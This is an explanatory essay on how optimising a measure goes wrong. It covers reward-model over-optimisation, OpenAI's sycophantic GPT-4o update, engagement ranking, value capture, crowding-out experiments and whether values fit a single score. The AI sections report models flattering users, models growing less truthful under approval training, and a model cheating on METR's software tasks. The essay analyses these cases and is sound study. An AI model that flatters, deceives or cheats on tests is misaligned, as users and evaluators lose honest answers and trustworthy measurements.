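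The reward model's accuracy on the best answers seems to matter most. In a theoretical comparison in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly soon did nearly as well as a perfect one. A model that was wrong only about the top answers looked acceptable under light optimisation, but its results collapsed under heavy optimisation. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount and so still picks the best one.

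More data about people's preferences allows developers to optimise further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment using 600 to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter model. They found that the largest achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M. They have not yet tested the relationship on human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation,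 but that each round helps less than the last.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance where the harm will begin, and should therefore limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Gao and his colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. But they could check their prediction against a gold score, which a company usually doesn't have.

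### Approval, engagement and votes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

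Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, its automated tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it based its decision to launch on the quantitative results. It finished the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong and began to restore the old version on Monday. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

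This is the company's own early diagnosis, and the company gave no figures for how much each change contributed. If it is right, the new signal changed the balance enough to make the model behave as if honesty mattered much less, even though nobody had removed honesty from the objective.

Social media companies use a similar signal when they rank posts by engagement, such as clicks and replies. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts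 the algorithm chose for them.

Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also show people more posts they already agree with. Stated preferences are probably a better objective than clicks, but they too leave something out if you think people should hear opposing views.

Competition for an audience can also make a model less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people (all played by GPT-4o mini) chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in the runs below, also trained it to predict the audience's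 comments. They had told the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to check messages about new items for harmful content.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales contests won against the untrained model | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
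| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post raised the number to 80.

The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, whereas Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different runs. In the run with the 6.3-point sales gain, misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

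El and Zou present the harm as a consequence of competitive success, but the table only partly supports this. Qwen's pitches became more misleading although it won hardly any more sales, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the other gains were measured only in simulation. The experiment is decent evidence that training for approval tends to reduce truthfulness when nothing in the objective protects it, but the effects are mostly small and not inevitable.

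### When a machine cheats on its test

The score on a test of ability can also omit how the machine got its answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up.

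GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on METR's test depended heavily on how the evaluators scored cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), it was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure doesn't measure how well the model does the intended work. The lower one may be too low, because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating.

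The test also has few tasks long enough to support the higher figure. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A single number for the model's ability would hide all of this, so an evaluator should publish both figures and the rate of cheating.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

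Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what they want, and learn about it from what they do. *The Off-Switch Game*, an earlier paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, showed that such a machine can have a reason to let people stop it.

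Suppose a digital assistant could book you a non-refundable holiday. It calculates a 60% chance that you would like the holiday, which would be worth 10 points to you, and a 40% chance that you wouldn't, which would be worth −10. Booking without asking is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, it books only when you want the holiday, which is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). It therefore asks first, and doesn't book if you say no.

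The assistant has no reason to ask once it is certain, even if it is wrong. It also has less reason to ask if people make mistakes. If you gave the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, the assistant would calculate that booking without asking was better. People do misjudge what is good for them, so the designer has to decide how much error the assistant should expect.

Uncertainty helps much less when the machine can't ask. Suppose the piano app gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that the student's utility is a and that it is ln a + ln b. If it maximises the average of the two, it will schedule about 9.1 hours of practice, though the figure depends on how the designer scales the hypotheses against each other. If the second hypothesis is true, that schedule leaves the student with a utility of 2.10, down from the 2.77 she started with. If no hypothesis includes friends, the app will neglect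 them, however uncertain it is about everything else. The designer still has to think of everything that might belong in the objective, even though she no longer has to know the right one.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have strict objective functions. He also proposes ways that uncertainty might prevent severe unintended consequences, but he presents these as conjectures.

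### Correcting the objective along the way

People can also revise the objective as the results come in. In the piano example, the student starts with two hours of practice. At that point, a little more practice is worth about four times as much to her as the same amount of time with friends, so she tells the app to increase practice. She tells it to stop increasing practice at five hours, when a little more time on either is worth the same to her.

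Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular correction of this sort keeps making the person better off, but only under demanding assumptions. She must know which attributes currently matter most to her and put those in the objective. The machine must not waste resources, meaning it may reduce an omitted attribute only to gain more of an included one. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often she intervenes. If the machine might destroy things for almost no gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Finally, the machine must not interfere with her attempts to correct it.

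They consider a second protection, which requires the machine to leave every omitted attribute as it found it. The student's objective could then do no harm. But the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which is the original difficulty again.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update succeeded because users and staff could see the flattery within days and the company could restore the old version. Correcting a system afterwards is much less useful against a blackout, which does its damage at once, or a slow decline in how neighbours treat each other, which people may never trace to a feed. In such cases people need to examine the machine's plans before it acts.

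### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should be a good assistant, which is different from giving users whatever they prefer. When people compare two answers during training, they are mostly judging which is more helpful or less harmful. Developers should treat these choices as evidence about the standards, not as the thing to satisfy.

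This proposal explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update better than a theory based on preferences does. Many users liked the flattering answers, so on a simple preference view the update was an improvement. But a good assistant doesn't tell people that a bad plan is brilliant, even if they would enjoy it. The proposal also fits the view that maximising can itself be the mistake. An honest assistant must avoid deceiving people, but it doesn't need to make as many true statements as it can.

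People still have to decide what each role requires, and they disagree. A customer may think a good sales assistant mentions the cheaper product, while the shop paying for the assistant may disagree. Standards also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training records people's judgements at one moment, and that the model keeps following them while its users and the world change. This problem affects judgements about roles as much as any other preference.

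Writing a standard down also does not ensure that a machine will meet it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery when the company released the update, and El and Zou had told their models to be truthful. Developers have to train for the standard and test whether the model meets it, which usually means giving it a score. If they then maximise that score, they are optimising for a proxy again.

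## Checking what the pursuit of a measure does to people

Pursuing a measure can do harm even if the measure is accurate and nobody games it, because people change as they pursue it. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which presumably counted their steps correctly. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen suspects that the friends never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

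### How a score replaces a value

Nguyen calls this value capture. Under his definition, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, such as wanting to be healthy. Her setting offers an explicit and usually simplified version of one of them, such as a daily step count. That version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life.

Someone who counts her steps may stop caring about anything but steps. More often, perhaps, she would still say she cares about health, but she judges whether a day went well by the count. Nguyen calls this second form application capture.

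Using a score isn't always value capture. Someone who walks all week to raise her step count is still in charge of her goals if she asks herself every few months whether she feels better, and would drop the count if she didn't. Nguyen has heard from many people who began this way and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, such as corporate law or service to poor communities, and this made many of them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that they should go to the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some were only responding to incentives, because employers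 read the rankings too. A student who picks a school to improve her job prospects hasn't been captured, and Espeland and Sauder based this finding on online discussions, where students' reasons aren't always clear.

Scores are attractive partly because people tend to trust information that is easy to take in. They also make it easy for people to justify themselves to strangers. An academic can mention her citation count in seconds, but might need an afternoon to explain why her work matters. Finally, a score provides a clear goal, which is a relief to anyone tired of weighing vague ones.

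### Why scores suit games

Games offer the same relief, and Nguyen loves them. In his book *The Score*, released in January 2026, he asks why scores can make play delightful but make work lifeless. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he described value capture as what happens when "the simplified version takes over".

In a game, this takeover is temporary. A chess player tries hard to trap a king for an hour, mostly for the pleasure of trying, and then stops caring about the king. The game's designers chose its goal to make play enjoyable, and anyone who doesn't enjoy it can play something else. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and began to come home rested and happy.

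Administrators need grades that mean the same thing in every classroom, so that they can compare thousands of students they have never met. Such grades leave out much of what a teacher who knows a student could say about her work. Nguyen argues that the problem doesn't depend on bad intentions, because any large organisation needs information that people far away can understand. But a number designed for that purpose is unlikely to be a good goal for one person's life.

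He thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable. Shared targets for vaccination or carbon emissions may be worth adopting even if they fit each person's values less well, because millions of people have to work towards the same thing. Someone who has failed to exercise for twenty years may also be better off letting a step count define health for her than relying on her own subtler idea of it.

### Goods inside and outside a practice

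In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described what a person captured by a measure stands to lose. He imagined an adult teaching chess to a clever child who has no interest in it but likes sweets. The adult gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has no reason not to cheat if he can get away with it. The adult hopes that he will come to enjoy what chess itself offers, including a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. If he then cheats, he only deprives himself of these.

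Sweets, money and status are external goods. People can get them in many ways besides playing chess, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The goods internal to chess can come only from chess or something very like it, and one player's brilliant new idea benefits everyone else who plays. MacIntyre called an activity of this kind a practice, and his examples include farming, physics and portrait painting. Practices need institutions, such as clubs and universities, but these have to raise money and compete for status, so they are always liable to corrupt the practices they support.

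If the adult could measure the quality of the child's thinking perfectly, and gave him sweets for that instead of for winning, the child would gain nothing by cheating. But he might still be playing only for sweets, and he would probably stop when they ran out. A better measure won't correct that part of the problem, because it comes from how the adult uses the measure.

The two kinds of good are compatible, since plenty of grandmasters love chess and also like prize money. Experiments must therefore test whether an external reward weakens the original motive, an effect economists call crowding out.

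### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At six randomly chosen centres, they then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. After twelve weeks, they removed it without explanation.

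| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her time into a service with a price, so they bought as much as they wanted, and they still saw it as a service after the price fell to zero. This would be crowding out, but the other explanation involves no change of motive. The contract didn't specify the penalty for lateness, and some parents may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine taught them that they faced nothing worse than a small charge, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that their data can't rule out either explanation.

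More lateness isn't necessarily a loss. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after half past four, so the 10-shekel fine roughly covered the cost of the extra care. But the money went to the owner, while the teachers stayed late for no extra pay.

Some economists doubt the data. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes Ariel Rubinstein, who complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In a short draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini report repeating the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again, most of all among families who had often been late before the fine. This does not quite fit the first explanation, which suggests that the fine removed the scruples of conscientious parents, although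 people who are often late can have scruples too.

A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began to fine late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child. Deschamps and Pénin think these features protected parents' sense of obligation. The threat of exclusion could also have reduced lateness by itself, since parents knew they risked something worse than a fine. There was no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes as well.

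### Paying blood donors

The argument about crowding out is older than the Haifa experiment. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, compared Britain's system of unpaid blood donation with the American one, which bought much of its blood. He argued that payment discourages altruistic donors and attracts people who have a reason to hide their illnesses. The World Health Organization took a similar view for nearly forty years, according to *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013).

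These three economists reviewed trials and observational studies of real donations and came to the opposite conclusion. As quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, they report that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations, the exception being a free cholesterol test, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. They had safety data for 15 of the rewards and found no effect on safety. One of the largest increases came from Italy, where a paid day off work led to 40% more donations a year, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*.

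*Rewarding Altruism*, by the same economists, describes an American field experiment with nearly 100,000 people. People were more likely to give blood when the Red Cross offered them a $5, $10 or $15 gift card, and larger amounts had a larger effect. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, but *Rewarding Volunteers*, a later report on the experiment, found no long-term effects.

*Will There Be Blood?* (2012) examined nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives and found that offering a reward increased donations, but that a substantial part of the increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives that had no reward. An organiser who counted donations only at her own drive would therefore overstate what the reward had achieved.

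Earlier researchers found the reverse, but Macis points out in *When field studies diverge* that the first of these studies were uncontrolled and used unrepresentative samples, while later ones asked people what they would do in imaginary situations. Perhaps the best evidence for Titmuss is a 2008 Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson. It tested whether students would agree to take the health examination for new blood donors, which is different from giving blood. Offering about $7 reduced the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but had no clear effect on men.

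The size of a reward can also matter. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues) found that in Argentina only the more valuable rewards increased donations. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people to answer questions from an intelligence test, and those who got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra.

So Titmuss was probably wrong about modest rewards, at least for the number and safety of donations. But the trials don't test everything he feared, because they mostly ran for short periods and offered gifts or time off, in places where people still think of giving blood as a kindness. He also worried that a society that buys blood would lose an occasion for generosity between strangers, and a count of donations can't measure that loss. Penalties may be riskier than rewards, as research cited by Deschamps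 and Pénin suggests. An official considering either can try it in some places first and watch what happens after it stops.

### The real speed of a car

A measure can also distract people from what they give up to improve it. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), the social critic Ivan Illich estimated that the typical American man devoted 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the time he spent driving it, parking it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles for those hours, an average of 4.7 miles an hour, which is about the pace of a brisk walk.

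The division is correct, but the 1,600 hours are hard to believe. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. If parking takes another 50, the man must spend 1,250 hours earning the rest, which is more than 60% of a full-time working year of 2,000 hours. The result changes a lot under other assumptions:

| Time counted | Hours a year | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Illich's estimate | 1,600 | 4.7 mph |
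| Driving, parking and a fifth of a working year | 750 | 10 mph |
| Driving, parking and a tenth of a working year | 550 | 13.6 mph |
| Driving and parking only | 350 | 21.4 mph |

With the more plausible figures, the car is about as fast as a bicycle, or somewhat faster. The comparison also treats an hour at work as equal to an hour in traffic, though some people enjoy their jobs, and it leaves out the car's usefulness for carrying children or shopping. Even so, Illich counted something a speedometer can't show, the time spent working to pay for the car. If the man works 400 hours a year for that, he couldn't average more than about 19 miles an hour even if the car delivered him instantly.

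Illich's stronger argument was that once most people drive, shops and employers move further apart, so those who would rather walk have to drive as well. The extra miles then count as output, although they may bring people no closer to what they need. David Metz, a former chief scientist at Britain's Department for Transport, pointed out in 2008 that for decades people in Britain had spent about an hour a day travelling, while the distance they covered grew by more than half. They had used the extra speed to go further. Longer journeys may lead to better jobs or schools, but a faster road probably won't give people more free time.

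### Faster work and lost skill

Something similar can happen to time saved at work. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers began writing code, which gave engineers more of other people's code to check. Some employees sent the AI one last request before lunch so it could work while they were away.

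Many enjoyed this at first, because the tools let them do things they previously couldn't. Ranganathan and Ye warn that the extra work can build up unnoticed and lead to exhaustion and worse decisions. A firm that counts only completed tasks would record the whole change as a gain. The researchers observed a single company and had no comparison group, so they can't say how common the pattern is.

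People may also lose skills that they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

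The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. Another possibility is that they were tired or rushed, because the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed alone before they started using it. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

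If the loss of skill is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without help. Few people mind that drivers with satellite navigation have become worse at reading maps, but in a colonoscopy the doctor has to notice if the system fails or misses something. Hospitals can check for the loss by regularly measuring how well doctors perform in some unaided examinations. A manager interested only in the total number of growths found would have no reason to do this.

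### The defence of metrics

That remedy is itself a metric. Metrics can do harm, but having none is often worse. MacIntyre held that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods. This may be true of chess, but it is a dangerous principle for professions that other people depend on, because it leaves experts to judge their own performance.

In the early 1990s, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, became worried that too many babies were dying after heart surgery there. He collected figures, but for years senior colleagues resisted what he told them. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have been expected at a typical hospital. The parents had no way to judge the surgery for themselves, but they could have learned of the danger from even a crude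 comparison of death rates.

Metrics can also restrain favouritism. A large school district in Florida used to rely on teachers and parents to nominate children for its gifted programme. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano found in 2016 that when the district began to test every child, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified, though the minimum standard had not changed. The adults had overlooked these children despite knowing more about them than a test score can show.

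The historian Theodore Porter explained the appeal of such numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). People who know a place or a craft well can make subtle judgements, but strangers can't easily check them. Numbers leave out much of the detail, so people with little in common can understand and compare them. Nguyen repeats Porter's example of the hide, an old English unit defined as enough land to support a family. A hide was larger where the soil was poor, so it reflected the land's worth to its farmer better than the acre did. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, so a soldier who was promised one had to trust whoever marked it out. If he was promised ten acres, he could have them surveyed.

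Porter also found that officials tend to adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its methods of cost–benefit analysis while railways, power companies and rival agencies were challenging its projects. Opponents could dispute its figures, but the figures could also hide the Corps' own choices, and Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

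The case for using a measure is strongest when outsiders can use it to decide where to look. If a hospital's death rates are high, for example, people who understand surgery can find out why, with an outsider present.

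## Deciding whether the values at stake fit a single score

When an objective leaves out something valuable, the natural fix is to add it. A council that forgot about traffic noise can subtract a set number of pounds for each decibel a household is exposed to. This works only if the council can say how much saved time would make up for any given amount of noise. It usually can, at least roughly. But some people who object to an optimised outcome think that what it left out can't be added to the objective, whatever weight it is given.

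### What a single score requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit a single score. They considered preferences between gambles, which include certain outcomes as a special case, and set four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
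- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers by comparing outcomes with gambles. We can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If she is indifferent between a quiet street and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the quiet street has a utility of 0.7.

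The theorem requires only that she can always rank quiet and speed, not that they share a common ingredient. (John Harsanyi later used the same axioms to argue for maximising total welfare.) Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be ranked rejects completeness. Someone who gives safety absolute priority over comfort rejects continuity, and someone who sets a fixed limit on risk may reject independence. Transitivity is harder to give up, because a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no option she can settle on.

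### A choice of careers

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. After careful thought, you judge that neither is better. If they were equally good, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but for most people it wouldn't settle the matter. It seems to follow that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. This is called the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974.

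Chang uses a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea to argue that when neither of two options, such as two careers, seems better, the reason need not be that you don't know which one is. You may judge that neither drink tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. Since you are the authority on what tastes better to you, it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

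Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, but by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo, for example, seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. A small change in one respect surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

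Chang's argument resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable", as the paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap".

John Broome thinks vagueness explains the hard cases themselves. In a 1997 essay he argued that it can be neither true nor false that one career is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If the lawyer's salary rises gradually from almost nothing to a fortune, law starts out worse than philosophy and ends up better. If law were definitely neither better nor worse for some range in between, the top of that range would presumably be blurred, since no exact salary marks it. At a salary inside the blur, it is false that philosophy is better, but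 not false that law is better. Broome held that this difference is enough to make law better, which means the salary isn't in the blur. He concluded that a definite middle range can't have blurred edges, so the blur must fill the whole middle. Critics have mostly attacked the step from "not false" to "better".

Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases of a vague word arbitrarily. If you had to sort a balding man into "bald" or "not bald", you could toss a coin, and nobody who sorted him differently would be making a mistake. But a coin toss wouldn't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people could still give reasons on either side. This difference is some evidence for Chang's view, but it isn't conclusive, because people might also refuse to toss a coin over a vague word if something important depended on it, such as whether an injury counts as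 "serious".

If Broome is right, an analyst can repeat her calculation with every reasonable set of weights and report which options win under at least one of them. Chang, however, argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even giving each option a range of scores can't represent parity. On either view, the analyst can test an apparent tie by improving one option slightly. If the people choosing still can't decide, the options were not equally good, and a calculation that gave them the same score was more precise than anyone's judgement.

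### The best option, or one that nothing beats

Without a complete ranking, there may be no best option, but people can still choose sensibly. Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. If all the options can be ranked, the two are the same. But if you are choosing between law and philosophy and can't rank them, both may be maximal although neither is optimal.

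Sen's example was the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Choosing either haystack is maximal, meaning that no other option is better, but starving isn't, because choosing either haystack would be better. The donkey therefore has a good reason to eat, even though it has no reason to choose one haystack over the other.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, makes a similar point about a promise to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain. If you take her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can complain if some other sight is more impressive, but not merely because the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be ranked.

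But choosing maximal options one at a time can leave someone with something worse than an option she rejected. A graduate might turn down law with the extra $1,000 for philosophy, then give up philosophy for law without it. Neither switch was to something worse, but she ends up $1,000 poorer. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse. A public body whose members change every few years may find this harder, so it helps to keep a record of rejected options.

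### Absolute priority

Other people can rank every option but still can't use a single score. Suppose a transport ministry always prefers the safer plan, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when two plans are equally safe. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can represent an ordering that puts safety first and uses comfort only to break ties, when both values vary continuously. If such a score existed, a comfortable plan would score higher than an uncomfortable one at the same level of safety, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps at different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because even the least comfortable plan at a higher level would score more than the most comfortable plan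 at a lower level. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have its own fraction. This is impossible because there are more levels of safety than fractions, since mathematicians can list all the fractions one by one but can't do this for the real numbers.

If both values come in whole steps, a single score can give one strict priority over the other. A ministry that counts lives saved and rates comfort from 0 to 100 can give each life 101 points, so that no amount of comfort outweighs a life. But this scoring fails once there is risk. A 1% chance of saving a life would be worth 1.01 points on average, so the score would favour two points of comfort, even though strict priority would still put the chance of saving a life first.

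The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences can still be scored without the continuity axiom if they satisfy the other three. Each score is then an ordered list of numbers. People compare the first numbers and use later ones only to break ties. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) apply this to decisions made in stages. They consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are enough in this case, one for safety and one for everything else.

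Strict priority is coherent, but it sacrifices large benefits for even the smallest gain in the value ranked first. Suppose £50 million would pay either for a crash barrier that prevents one death every thousand years or for operations that restore the sight of 20,000 people. Strict priority for preventing deaths requires the barrier. It would also require lowering the speed limit whenever that prevented any deaths, even if hardly anyone could then get to work. Because two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, the lower-ranked value would almost never affect a decision. Few people who say that safety comes first would accept these consequences.

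They may mean that safety should meet some minimum, after which other things count. This is much more reasonable, but it can conflict with independence, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show. For example, suppose an ambulance service wants to save as much money as possible while keeping its average response time at eight minutes or less:

| Plan | Money saved | Average response | Within the limit? |
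|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | 8 minutes | Yes |
| B | £3 million | 10 minutes | No |
| C | Nothing | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Coin toss each morning between A and C | £0.5 million | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Coin toss each morning between B and C | £1.5 million | 7 minutes | Yes |

The service prefers A to B, but it prefers the coin toss between B and C to the one between A and C. No utility function can produce both preferences. A manager might see this as a flaw in the limit, because an average allows fast responses on some days to make up for slow ones on others. Or she might accept the limit and reject the axiom.

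### Friendship and money

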